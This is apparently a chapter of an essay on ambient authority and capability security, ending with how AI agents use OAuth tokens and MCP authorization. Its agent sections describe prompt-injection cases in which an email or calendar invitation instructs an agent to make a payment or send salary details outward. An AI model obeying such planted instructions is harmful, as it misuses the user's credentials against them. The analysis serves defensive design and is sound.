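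With these flags, neither `nice-date` nor the rest of Ann's program can read `/ann/notes`, but `nice-date` can still read everything in `/ann/weather` and send it to the weather server. Deno checks whether the process has permission to contact a server, not which package is making the request. The package does not choose a permission when it makes the request, and the server's name does not carry one. Both answers in the test from Miller and colleagues' paper are therefore no. The process has less authority than Ann, but that authority is still ambient for the code inside it.

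Even a short list of permitted servers can let malicious code send out stolen data. ChainDrop, for example, could send stolen data to GitHub if it could not reach the attacker's own server, so permission to contact GitHub would have been enough. Permission to start other programs is riskier, because those programs run outside Deno's limits. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examined 6,239 malicious packages and found that 12.6 percent of those from 2024 and 2025 used only one or two sensitive functions, up from 5.1 percent in 2021. About half of these minimal packages imported only the module for starting programs and used it to run a single shell command.

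### Permissions for each package

Hardened JavaScript turns JavaScript into an object-capability language. A program first freezes the built-in objects, so that no package can change them for the others. It then loads packages into *compartments*, each with its own global variables. A compartment has no access to files or the network unless the code that creates it supplies objects that provide it. By default, it cannot read the clock either, because accurate timing can help hostile code extract information from other code. `nice-date` could still format any date it received, but Ann's program would have to supply today's date.

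LavaMoat, a tool from the developers of the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, applies this to existing projects. It runs each package in a compartment and restricts it to the built-in modules, global variables and other packages that a policy file allows it to use. LavaMoat can generate a first version of this file from the packages' code. Developers still have to review it, since a policy generated after a malicious update would permit whatever the update does.

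Ferreira and colleagues tested per-package permissions on three past attacks, including those on `eslint-scope` and `event-stream`. They found that none of the packages had needed any permissions before the attacks, so they ran the malicious versions without any. Their system stopped all three attacks and slowed ordinary programs by an average of 0.2 percent. They also examined 5,042 updates to popular packages and their dependencies in 2018, and only 27 needed more permissions than the previous version. A new request for network access would therefore have been unusual enough for a developer to notice.

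Cornelissen and Balliu built NodeShield, which can also enforce such permissions. They report that it could have prevented 66 of 67 known attacks, but most of these came from packages that were malicious from their first release, where the result depends on a developer reading the list of permissions and refusing some of them. Four packages provide a better test of automatic protection, because they began as harmless and later received a malicious update that acted when a program used them. NodeShield stopped three of these attacks. It missed the one in `node-ipc`, whose harmless version already used files and the network, so the malicious version needed no new permissions. NodeShield added less than a millisecond to a server's response time but increased memory use by 43 to 251 percent.

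A package without file access might still open a file by calling another package that has that access. Ferreira and colleagues prevented this by requiring every package to hold all the permissions of the packages it imports. The rule makes permissions easy to interpret, but it is also why so many simple packages ended up with the "all" permission.

Their system and NodeShield both let a program pass an object to a package that could not have obtained the object itself. A package that writes log messages could receive an open file from its caller and need no file permission, just as `cat` receives its files from the shell. If a developer gives the package the whole file module, the package can open any file that the process can, just by naming it. Authority over files is then ambient again within that package.

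### Authority as a function argument

Pony is a programming language in which a function needs a suitable value as an argument before it can use the network or files. When a program starts, Pony gives its main part a value called `AmbientAuth`, which stands for everything the program may do. The main part can derive narrower values from it. Pony's *Authority Hierarchy* includes this example, in which a program prepares to look up internet addresses:

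```pony
let net = NetAuth(env.root)
let dns = DNSAuth(net)
let resolver = DNSResolver(dns)
```

Here `env.root` is the `AmbientAuth` value. The first line derives authority over the network from it, and the second narrows that authority to looking up addresses. The resolver receives only the narrow value. The compiler would reject the program if the resolver's code used that value to open a file or accept connections. These checks don't slow the running program, because they happen during compilation and the values contain no data.

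Despite its name, `AmbientAuth` makes authority explicit, since code that does not receive the value cannot use it. But the value does not always designate the resource. A Pony server that accepts connections receives both a `TCPListenAuth` value and the number of the port to listen on, and the same value would work for another port. This satisfies Property D but not Property A, like the certificate in the SPKI example. A date formatter has no reason to receive such a value, so it still has none of this authority.

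Rust's convention of marking ambient authority with an `AmbientAuthority` argument is weaker because any code can create the argument by calling `ambient_authority()`, as the example in docs.rs' *Ambient Authority* does. Docs.rs also tells programmers to set up a code checker that rejects Rust's ordinary file and network functions in their own code. *PermRust* (2025) describes a prototype that goes further by restricting input and output to code that owns a token. The prototype treats capabilities as keys, so designating a resource remains separate from having authority over it.

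### Plugins and their manifests

A plugin adds features to a finished program, and the person who installs it is often not a programmer. Browser extensions come with a *manifest*, a file that lists the websites and browser functions the extension requests access to. The browser shows the user the more sensitive requests and blocks anything not on the list. If an update to a Chrome extension requests significantly more access, Chrome turns the extension off until the user agrees.

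The permissions in the manifest apply to the whole extension, so a date formatter inside an extension that may read every website can read every website too. Developers also tend to request more permissions than they need, according to earlier studies of browser extensions, Android apps and Alexa skills reviewed in *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

Chrome's `activeTab` permission works more like a handle. An extension gets access to a page only when the user clicks the extension while viewing that page. The click both selects the page and grants access to it. The access ends when the user closes the tab or goes to another site.

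Visual Studio Code extensions also have manifests, but these describe the features an extension adds and do not limit what it can do. An extension that changes the editor's colors can run code that reads files, contacts servers and starts programs with the editor's authority.

### Skills and tool servers for AI agents

AI agents now have plugins too. An *agent skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts. After a user installs it, the agent follows the instructions and may run the scripts. A *tool server* is a program that offers functions to an agent, such as database search, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A locally installed tool server normally runs under the user's account, so it can open the user's files even if none of its advertised functions involve files.

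Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. A language model read every file in each skill and recorded what the skill appeared able to do:

| Access | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Use passwords or other credentials | 13% |

Seven in ten skills had at least one kind of sensitive access. The skills direct the agent to use only the permissions it already has, which Pandey and colleagues describe as its "existing ambient authority".

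The percentages come from reading the files, not from running the skills. When the group ran nearly all of the skills in a sandbox, usually once each, only about one in twelve ran a shell command. One run tests only a small part of a skill, so the true share is probably between the two figures. As far as the group could tell, most of the access had an innocent purpose. Its scan marked 5.4 percent of the skills as suspicious or malicious, and reviewers who read 140 of the others in full found no threats.

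A skill's author can list the tools it uses. Unlike the permissions in a browser extension's manifest, the listed tools are those the agent may use without asking the user first, and in at least one major agent the skill can still call every tool that is not listed. Of 6,061 skills whose settings the group could read, only 770 listed anything, and 457 of those left out something the skill could do. Extensions usually have the opposite problem of listing more than they need. An extension stops working if its author leaves out a permission it needs, whereas a skill works just as well with an incomplete list.

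There is less evidence about tool servers. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) counted calls to sensitive functions in the servers' code and found that calls affecting files and memory were less common than those involving the network or the operating system. Servers for software developers made the most such calls.

Reviewing a plugin before installation helps only until the plugin changes. Of the 2,871 skills that declared dependencies, 2,830 did not fix the version of at least one, so a new release of somebody else's package could change what the skill runs. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found a similar gap in the MCP registry, which does not track versions of the definitions that tell an agent what a server's tools do. A server can therefore offer different tools from the ones its user approved, under the same name.

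## Why designers keep choosing ambient authority

Java had permissions for individual packages long before LavaMoat brought them to JavaScript. Java's Security Manager could let one package open a file and stop another in the same process from doing so. Few programs used it, and Java's maintainers disabled it in 2025.

The history of ambient authority helps to test several explanations for why it is still so common. It may take less code, because nobody has to pass a handle through every layer of a program. Some programs do not know what they will need until a request arrives, and installed software expects to open things by name. Organizations also keep their rules and records by person. Designers may also choose ambient authority because the harm falls on users and not on them, or because they were taught that it is equivalent to explicitly designated authority.

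### How Java worked out permissions from the callers

Java 1.0 did not restrict programs already on the computer. *Applets*, small programs that a browser downloaded with a web page, could not read or write files and could contact only the server they came from. But both kinds of code tried to open a file by passing its path to the standard library, so the library had to determine which code was calling it.

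It looked at the *call stack*, the list of functions that have started and not yet finished. Each function has an entry on the stack, called a *frame*, which disappears when the function returns. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, describe the version of this check that all the major Java vendors adopted. Before a risky operation, Java goes through the frames from newest to oldest:

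1. If the policy forbids this function's code to use the resource, Java refuses the request.
2. If the function has switched on its own permission for the resource, Java allows the request and looks no further.
3. If the function has switched that permission off, Java refuses.
4. Otherwise, Java moves on to the next older frame.

If the search reached the end of the stack, Netscape's version refused the request, while Sun's and Microsoft's allowed it.

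For example, an applet might call a spelling checker installed on the computer, and the checker has to read its dictionary. The applet isn't allowed to read files, so Java would normally block the read when the search reached the applet's frame. The checker can avoid this by switching on its own permission just before it opens the dictionary. In Sun's version, programmers did this with the `doPrivileged` function.

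Stack inspection would partly protect Hardy's compiler. If an applet named `BILL` as the debugging file, the search would reach the applet's frame and Java would refuse. But if the compiler, to update `STAT`, had already switched on its permission to write to its own directory, the search would stop before reaching the applet's frame, and the billing records would be lost. As with Tymshare's hats, the programmer has to select the right authority at the right moment. The search also misses code that has finished running. An applet could leave a file name in a shared variable and return, and a trusted function that opened the file later would have no applet on its stack.

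In this design, the file name still carries no authority. Some vendors called it "capability-based", but Wallach and Felten say that is incorrect and compare the design to the effective user ID in Unix.

### Why Java's vendors did not choose capabilities

In 1997, less than two years after Java 1.0 came out, Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues compared stack inspection with a capability design in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*. They thought the language suited capabilities well because programs cannot forge references to objects. Java already represented an open file as a handle that a program could read without further checks. To limit an applet to one directory, a programmer could give it a small object that added the directory's path to every file name and passed the request to a more powerful object hidden inside. Capabilities also needed no search of the stack, whereas stack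 inspection had the highest runtime overhead of the designs they compared.

But any Java program could open a file by name through the standard library. A capability version would have had to close off those functions, breaking existing programs that relied on them. Stack inspection let old applets run unchanged, which is probably why Java's designers chose it. This is good evidence that installed software keeps designers choosing ambient authority, since Java had acquired enough software to have that effect in under two years.

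Teaching explains this case less well. Wallach and colleagues wrote that the designs were in theory "equivalently secure", but they also compared them on ten criteria, so they knew they had a choice. An older belief may have influenced them more. They called the free sharing of capabilities a "fundamental flaw", and for possible remedies they cited Kain and Landwehr's 1987 paper, which had relied on Boebert. The objection was fair for Java, which has shared variables, but not for KeyKOS.

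### Why its maintainers gave up on the Security Manager

In 1998, Java 1.2 extended the limits from applets to all code, and a policy file could grant each package its own permissions. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to retire the Security Manager, reports that only "a handful" of applications came with such a file. Terse Systems' *Self-Protecting Sandbox using SecurityManager* (2015) gives a programmer's impression that server applications usually turned the Security Manager off or gave themselves `AllPermission`, which allows everything. The two sources agree, although neither gives a count and OpenJDK was arguing for removal.

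By 2021 the original threat had mostly gone, because browsers no longer ran applets. OpenJDK's other complaints differ in how far they would apply to a library built on handles:

| Complaint about the Security Manager | Would it apply to handles? |
|---|---|
| Developers must work out and grant every permission a program needs | Yes, although the compiler can often find a missing handle |
| An application needs its libraries' permissions too, unless they use `doPrivileged` | No, because a library can use a handle that its caller could not use directly |
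| Maintainers must keep hundreds of permission checks correct | Mostly no, because code without a handle cannot make the request |
| Checking permissions is slow | No, because there is no stack to search |
| It cannot address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software problems listed in 2020 | Largely yes, because handles do not check a program's input either |

Inside Java's *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021), which gives one Java team member's own view, adds that the necessary permissions depend on the internal details of every package. Somebody therefore has to work them out again after each update. Handles would not remove this problem, because if a new version of a package needs the network, its callers have to supply a network handle, and perhaps their callers too.

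JDK 24, released in March 2025, will not start if anyone tries to turn on the Security Manager. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* recommends containers and similar tools instead. These limit a whole process rather than each package, and they move the work from Java's maintainers to the people who deploy each program.

Some developers objected. Firmstone appealed to the principle of least privilege in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*. Loïc Mathieu asked for a way to run a plugin without letting it start programs or open files outside one directory. Buckley (2024) replied for Oracle in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24* that the Java team viewed this as "intercepting" calls to the library. That description is fair when any plugin can make the call, but in a library built on handles, the plugin would have no such call to intercept.

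The search engine Elasticsearch was one of the few applications with its own Security Manager policy. Reelsen's *Elasticsearch Securing a search engine while maintaining usability* lists the drawbacks, including that the policy was fixed before startup and that many libraries had never been tested with the Security Manager. Elasticsearch replaced the Security Manager with its own system, described in Elastic's *Entitlements*, in which each plugin needs permission for actions such as managing threads. The new system is just as easy to misconfigure. According to Search Guard's *LDAP Authentication Broken in Elasticsearch 8.18.0*, a policy file omitted permission to make network connections, so users whose accounts were in a company directory could not log in. The code and the list of its permissions were in separate files, and nothing ensured that they matched. If the login code had required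 a network handle as an argument, the compiler would have rejected a call without one.

The Security Manager's failure is therefore strong evidence against adding fine-grained checks to a library that lets any code request a resource by name. It is much weaker evidence against handles, because Java's standard library never required them for opening files.

### Writing software without ambient authority in Midori

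Midori, an experimental operating system at Microsoft, had its own programming language and libraries, so its developers could do what Java's vendors could not. Duffy, who worked on it, says a program received a file object as an argument where a Unix program would call `open()` with a path. Each program's manifest listed the capabilities it needed, and the system decided which to grant before the program started.

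The rule even covered the time of day, which a program could read only through a `Clock` object. The language banned global variables whose contents could change, because a programmer might store a file-system object in one and so expose it to all the program's code. Duffy believes this ban made the system much more reliable, though he gives no figures.

Programmers had to learn new habits. A stopwatch, for example, needs the clock. They could pass a `Clock` every time they started or stopped the stopwatch, or supply one when they created it. The second way is more convenient, but anyone who receives the stopwatch can then use it to read the time. Duffy also gives the hypothetical example of a component that needs fifteen capabilities. Passing each one as a separate argument would be awkward, so he recommends grouping related capabilities into objects. He also reports that "big bags" of capabilities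 commonly grew over time.

These bags are the best evidence that people choose broad authority to save effort. Midori had no ambient authority, but its programmers still drifted toward something similar, since a function that receives a big bag can use everything inside it. They still managed to build an operating system despite the effort. The team included some of the designers of KeyKOS and its successors, so other programmers might have found it harder. Midori also had little use outside the team. As far as Duffy knows, nobody broke into the decoy machines the team set up, but he says they never got to prove Midori's security at scale.

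### The "current user" in web applications

A web server handles requests from many people, usually under one operating-system account and with one login to its database. Neither the kernel nor the database can tell Ann's request from Ben's. The *web framework*, the library on which programmers build the site, therefore works out who is logged in and stores the answer where any function can read it. Flask-Login, an add-on for the Python framework Flask, calls it `current_user`. Spring Security, which is for Java, attaches it by default to the thread that handles the request. A function for deleting invoices might look like this:

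```python
def delete_invoice(number):
    invoice = database.find_invoice(number)
    if invoice.owner != current_user:
        raise PermissionError
    invoice.delete()
```

The caller supplies only a number. The functions between the web page and this one don't have to mention the user, which saves a lot of typing in a large program. But the database would delete either Ann's invoice or Ben's. Only the two lines in the middle protect Ben's, and every function that touches an invoice needs its own copy of them. Code that runs overnight has no current user, and a hurried programmer may invent one with permission to do everything.

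The framework could instead give the code that handles Ann's request an object that finds only her invoices. `delete_invoice` would then receive an invoice object instead of an invoice number. The server cannot open everything in advance, as `tcpdump` does under Capsicum, because nobody knows which invoice Ann will ask for. Some part of the server therefore has to hold authority over all the invoices and turn numbers into objects. Unpredictable requests justify broad authority for that part, but not for every function that runs after it.

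Java programmers evidently like ambient authority. Java let them attach a user to a running thread, using some of the same machinery as the Security Manager. OpenJDK noted that programmers commonly used this feature for purposes unrelated to the Security Manager, and planned a replacement. Java 24 has no permissions for individual packages, but any function can still call `Subject.current` to find out on whose behalf it is running.

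### How few programs limit themselves

Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, searched the source code of nearly all packages for four operating systems. They looked for programs that give up some of their own authority through Capsicum, OpenBSD's `pledge()` and `unveil()`, or Linux's Landlock and Seccomp, which filters a program's system calls. They also counted how many of the processes running just after startup did so:

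| System | Packages that limit themselves | Processes after startup that do |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | 406 of 59,893 (0.68%) | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 396 of 63,706 (0.62%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 114 of 7,700 (1.48%) | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 43 of 30,763 (0.14%) | 3 of 47 |

The package figures are rough. They include packages that contain only documentation, and 97 of Debian's 406 are versions of Firefox. The search covered mainly C and C++ code and left out the core programs that come with OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Only Capsicum turns names into handles, so the survey mostly measures how rarely developers give up authority by any method.

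The amount of code does not explain the pattern. In `gmid`, a small server, the limits took 549 lines with Seccomp, 96 with OpenBSD's two calls and 28 with FreeBSD's Capsicum, yet FreeBSD has the lowest share of such packages. However, those counts leave out some of the work, because the developer also had to split `gmid` into two processes for Seccomp and Capsicum to be useful.

OpenBSD's startup figures fit the explanation based on installed software better. Its developers maintain both the kernel and the core programs, so they can change the two together. FreeBSD's developers can too, but only three of its startup processes used Capsicum. Being able to change the old programs evidently isn't enough unless somebody also makes it a priority.

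Programs that limit their own authority may still keep far more than they use. On OpenBSD, the network tool `arping` keeps 69 system calls for basic input and output, along with some terminal functions and access to the entire file system. The Linux version runs with nine system calls. This is a single program and the two systems differ, but `arping` probably doesn't use most of its permissions on OpenBSD.

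Developers also find it hard to tell what a program needs. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) paid seven developers with Seccomp experience to confine a 115-line program within an hour. The program checks whether a server is reachable and logs the result. Six produced a working version, and no two were the same. Their lists of allowed system calls ranged from 9 to 27 entries, and they added between 19 and 298 lines of code. Two forgot the call that the program needs to exit after an error. One recorded every call the program made and copied them all into the list, including calls needed only at startup.

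Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge that seven people are too few to generalize from, and the participants knew someone was watching. But all seven wanted to grant as few permissions as possible, so indifference does not explain why they granted too many.

Incentives may matter more outside a study. A developer who grants too little authority breaks the program and soon hears about it, whereas granting too much causes no trouble until an attack, and then mostly for users. Alhindi and Hallett cite interviews with 13 expert Linux users, which suggest that people may abandon a program if its developers remove features to confine it. This fits the view that designers avoid trouble for themselves and leave the harm to others, although the interviews don't test whether designers would choose differently if they bore the harm themselves. Maass and colleagues found in *A systematic analysis of the science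 of sandboxing* (2016) that widely used sandboxes rely mostly on coarse operating-system features and are nearly invisible to users of the confined software. These sandboxes require little change to other developers' code.

### The case for checking identities

Identity-based checks also have advantages besides saving effort. Suppose a company lets only its payroll staff read salaries, and Ben leaves the payroll department.

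Access control lists are easier to review than capabilities because they name people, as do the rules they enforce. A manager can compare the list for the salary file with the staff list. With capabilities, somebody would have to trace every reference to the file through running programs. Wallach and colleagues add that many organizations want to set policy centrally, so that employees cannot break it by accident or on purpose. An administrator can then approve a new program once for everybody, or block a malicious website before users see its permission request.

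**Revocation.** The administrator removes Ben from one group, and from then on the system refuses to open the file for him. Nobody has to find out which handles he received or whether he passed them on. Redell's forwarders can also revoke access, but only if someone set them up before giving Ben access.

**Accountability.** If the salaries leak, the company wants to know who read them, perhaps so it can go to court. A log of user accounts links each access to a person. Wallach and colleagues note that a capability can record who first received it, but if that person passes it on, the log will show the wrong person.

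Capability advocates have replies to all three. An access list that contains only Ann's name omits every program she runs and every package inside those programs, any of which could read the salaries and send them elsewhere. The manager who reviews the list sees who has permission, but many others may have authority. A log has the same gap, since it would have shown the Copay developer's account at work while `flatmap-stream` did the damage.

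Removing Ben from a list doesn't end all his access either, because on Unix he can still read any file he already has open. Midori's programmers could withdraw access using substitute objects much like Redell's forwarders, and a company could route all of Ben's access through one of these and switch it off when he changed jobs. If each recipient had a separate forwarder, the company could also use a log to distinguish Ben's requests from those of someone he shared access with, but it would have more objects to manage.

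These replies are most convincing when the danger comes from code, while the defenders' case is strongest for rules about people. A system can combine both approaches by using Ben's identity to decide which handles he receives when he logs in, and letting his programs use only the handles it gives them. IBM's System/38 combined them differently, by attaching optional access lists to its capabilities. Administrators would still need a convenient way to see and change what each person's handles allow, and Duffy says Midori's developers explored policy management much less than the system's architecture.

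## Language-model agents act through one identity for many requests

Web frameworks store the current user where any function can read it, and software for AI agents often treats credentials similarly. A person connects a mailbox once, and the agent uses the same credential for every message it reads, files or sends.

### From a sentence to a forwarded email

Suppose Ann asks an email agent to "forward Friday's invoice to Sam", and the agent reaches her mail through a tool server. The connection probably uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account at another service without knowing the password. When Ann connects her mailbox, she approves a list of *scopes*, which are kinds of action such as reading or sending mail. An *authorization server* then issues a *token*, a string that the agent's software sends with its requests. *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a report from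 the Decentralized Identity Foundation (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), compares such a token to a valet key, which lets someone park a car but not open its glovebox.

The language model searches the mailbox and finds that the invoice is message 4417. The rest happens in four steps:

1. The model writes a *tool call*, which consists of a function name and arguments: `forward_message(message="4417", to="sam@example.com")`.
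2. The *agent runtime*, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, looks up the token it has stored for the mail tool server and sends it along with the call.
3. The tool server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and includes the scope for sending mail.
4. The tool server calls Ann's mail service with a second token. The mail service checks that one and forwards the message.

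| Request | Who chooses the message and recipient? | Who chooses the credential? | Who checks the credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to runtime | Model | Nobody, as the call contains none | Nobody |
| Runtime to tool server | Model | Runtime | Tool server |
| Tool server to mail service | Model | Tool server | Mail service |

Both servers check whether the token permits forwarding mail, but not whether Ann wanted message 4417 to go to that address. If the model had picked Thursday's contract by mistake, every check would have given the same result.

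### One token, explicit for the runtime and ambient for the model

The two-question test asks whether the requester chooses the authority and whether the designation carries it. The answers depend on which request one looks at. When the runtime sends a request to the tool server, it chooses the authority explicitly by putting a token in a header marked `Bearer`, so called because anyone who bears the token can use it. The server refuses a request without one. The designation does not carry the authority, however, because the token does not identify a message and the identifier "4417" does not grant access to one.

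A model's tool call has no field for a credential, just as `open()` has none, and the model may have no information about which token the runtime will attach. It doesn't help much that the runtime selects the token, because it usually has one for each server and attaches it to every call to that server, whatever the arguments.

If an agent's token includes scopes for both reading and sending email, then reading a stranger's newsletter and sending a confidential contract use the same authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent passes it to a second agent that handles finance. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify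 the caller, but it has no way to check whether the request came from the user or from a stranger's email.

The *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), also from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, traces the problem to permissions that cover several resources, because the holder must name the resource separately. It recommends that the holder first derive a permission for the one resource it needs and use only that permission in the request.

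However, there is good reason to keep tokens away from the model. A cleverly worded message might cause it to reveal them, and anyone who obtains a bearer token can use it. Bucci and colleagues describe Alan Karp's proposal for an "Agent Policy Enforcer", a conventional program that holds all the secrets and uses them at the agent's request. This would protect the secrets from theft, but to prevent misuse as well, the enforcer would have to choose a suitable authority for each request or refuse it.

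### Whose identity the agent uses

Designers usually choose among four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Whom the service sees | What it narrows | What the agent's calls still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own token | Ann | Access to what Ann may do, within the approved scopes | Everything that Ann's token permits |
| A service account | An account that serves many users | Access to what the operator gave the account | The same access, whichever user is asking |
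| The agent's own identity | This agent | Access to what this agent needs | All of the agent's access |
| Token exchange | Ann, with the agent acting for her | The target service, the scopes and the time | Every resource that the scopes cover |

If the agent uses Ann's own token, it can do no more than she could, but the service's log does not distinguish her actions from the agent's. Bucci and colleagues compare sharing a token to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. Nobody can tell which of you came in, and you cannot shut your friend out without changing your code.

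A service account gives the agent an identity separate from Ann's, but may also give it access that she lacks. On Amazon Bedrock Agents, a platform for running agents, each agent uses a role that the operator sets up. Surapani and colleagues note that the services an agent calls can attribute every request to this role, but not to the person who asked. If the role may read salary files and Ann may not, the agent could fetch one for her, much as Hardy's compiler wrote to a file that its user could not write to.

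Giving each agent its own identity makes logs clearer and lets an operator shut down one agent without affecting the others. However, separate identities are hard to maintain when agents exist for only a few seconds. Bucci and colleagues expect tool servers to fall back on a longer-lasting identity, such as that of the user who wrote the prompt.

### Recording both the user and the agent

Token exchange can name both parties. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program trades one token for another. For Ann's email, it could work like this:

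1. The tool server sends the authorization server a token that represents Ann and another that represents the agent. It also names the mail service and the scopes it wants.
2. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether the agent may act for Ann.
3. It issues a new token for the mail service. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts for one minute.

The new token might contain:

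```json
{
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "sub": "ann",
  "act": { "sub": "email-agent" },
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send"
}
```

Here `aud` is the service that should accept the token, `sub` is the person it concerns, and `act` is the party acting for that person. The log can now record that the agent forwarded the message on Ann's behalf. But the token contains no reference to the invoice or Sam, so it would also work for another message and another recipient.

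A token issued under the standard does not always identify both parties. If the tool server sends only Ann's token in step 1, it gets back a token that identifies only Ann, which Jones and colleagues call *impersonation*. A token can also list earlier agents in a chain, but only for information, and the service must not use them when it decides whether to allow a request.

A careless token exchange can also grant more access than intended. A token that covers several services permits every requested scope at each of them. If a program requests `read` and `send` for both a mail service and a chat service, it can send chat messages even if it only needed to read them. Revoking the original token does not necessarily revoke the new one, because the standard does not link them after the exchange.

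In the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) writes that different kinds of token still lack a consistent way to represent a user and an agent together, and proposes one.

### Why better identification is not enough

A service can correctly identify the calling agent and still let it act on the wrong resource. Some OAuth systems improve on bearer tokens by requiring the caller to sign each request with a secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. But if the model picks the wrong message, the runtime still produces a valid signature for that request.

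AAuth, a draft protocol for agents by one of OAuth's authors, has four modes, and agents sign their requests in all of them. In the simplest mode, the service decides what to allow based only on the agent's identity. In the other three, the authorization also specifies a service and a scope, and can specify an account. Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that these three modes resist confused-deputy attacks and the identity-based mode does not. All four modes identify the agent equally well, so the difference comes from what the authorization covers.

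They judge those three modes somewhat too favorably. Elsewhere in the report, they point out that a capability for a group of resources protects less well than a capability for one, and the same reasoning applies to AAuth. A token for sending mail from Ann's account keeps the agent out of Ben's account, but it does not help the agent choose the right message in Ann's.

Identifying an agent also helps an investigator find out who gave it its task, and lets a company stop it if it misbehaves. But Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that a credential may permit a kind of action without recording the purpose or limits its owner had in mind. Identifying the agent more reliably does not supply that information.

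### How common broad grants are

Surveys suggest that organizations are giving agents authority faster than they are learning to control it. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 people who make decisions about IT and security:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Let AI take actions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| Say they can see how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
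| Can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |

When asked for their two main controls, only about a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Yet most agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organizations plan to tighten permissions once they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Developers who confine ordinary programs have a similar incentive to leave permissions broad.

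Surapani and colleagues cite another 2026 survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. Both surveys rely on self-reports by organizations. Neither measures how many resources an agent's token covers, so they are only indirect evidence that broad tokens are common.

The review found that tools with excessive privileges were a recurring problem, but it does not estimate how many agents have them. It also rated two arrangements that organizations can deploy today, Bedrock Agents and a tool server that uses OAuth, and found that neither had a way to narrow authority as one agent passed work to another. These ratings came from specifications and platform documentation, not from audits of working systems, and the review does not claim to cover the literature systematically.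 The ratings still show that the limitation is partly in the standard designs, so careful configuration alone would not remove it.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Because many agents reach their tools through MCP, its rules affect what their tokens can do. The current rules date from July 28, 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how a client, which is part of the agent's software, gets and uses a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds rules against theft and misuse. Together they provide:

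| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Whether to use authorization | Optional |
| Servers that communicate through a local program's standard input and output | Should take credentials from the environment, for example from environment variables |
| Servers that follow the rules for web connections | Must receive a token with every request |
| Tokens for a different server | The server must reject them |
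| Services behind the tool server | The server must use a separate token and must not pass on the client's |
| Scopes | The client should request only those it needs |
| Lifetime | Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens |

The strictest rules limit which server may accept a token. They stop a malicious calendar server from using the token it receives to read Ann's mail through the mail server, but they do not limit which of Ann's messages the mail server may forward.

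The rules for scopes are looser and let a token's authority grow. Suppose an agent has permission to read files and later needs to write one. The server refuses the request and names the missing scope. The client should then ask for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one, so that it keeps permissions it may need again. From then on, every call to that server carries permission to write, including calls that only read. Surapani and colleagues welcome this procedure because an agent can start with little authority and ask for more only when it needs it. The agent does start with little authority, but the procedure does not remove the write permission after the write.

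A server may determine which scopes a request needs from the request's arguments, so a designer could define narrow scopes for particular folders or recipients, but MCP does not require this.

The specification also uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy did. In the attack it describes, an attacker uses a stolen authorization code to get a token through an intermediary server without the user's consent. The remedy is for certain servers to get consent for each new client. Ann's agent could still forward the wrong invoice even if she had consented to everything correctly.

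MCP largely leaves developers to decide how a tool server gets authority over the services behind it. Stack Overflow's *is that allowed authentication and authorization in model context protocol* (2026) described this as outside the specification in January, when an earlier revision was in force. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) pointed in May to an open request for MCP to support token exchange, and reported that companies were improvising in the meantime. The July revision still requires a separate token for those services but doesn't specify how the server should get one on the user's behalf. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the revision as clarifying established OAuth practices and introducing no fundamentally new concepts.

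An earlier revision, from November 2025, let organizations handle authorization instead of individuals, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). This can spare employees repeated consent screens, but it changes who approves a connection, not which resource each call may use.

### Short-lived tokens and one agent per task

Ambient authority may be acceptable if there is very little of it. An operator could start a new agent for each task and give it a token that has only the necessary scopes and expires after a few minutes. Surapani and colleagues partly support this view. They would let agents make low-risk reads with narrow tokens and logging, and they consider explicit delegation less urgent when one organization runs a single agent with a fixed set of tools.

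This works well for some tasks. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and an invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. If the agent's only token can read that week's calendar and nothing else, the agent can't look up the salary or send the email, even if nobody recognizes the text as an attack. The token is still ambient for the model, but the model can do little with it, much as a `cat` confined to two open files could do little damage.

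Short token lifetimes also help. A service that checks tokens by itself may not learn that someone has canceled one, so the expiry time limits how long the agent can keep using it. But expiry doesn't depend on when the task ends, so a token may outlast the task by several minutes or expire halfway through. Many agents also work for hours, and MCP describes how their software can request *refresh tokens*, which it uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

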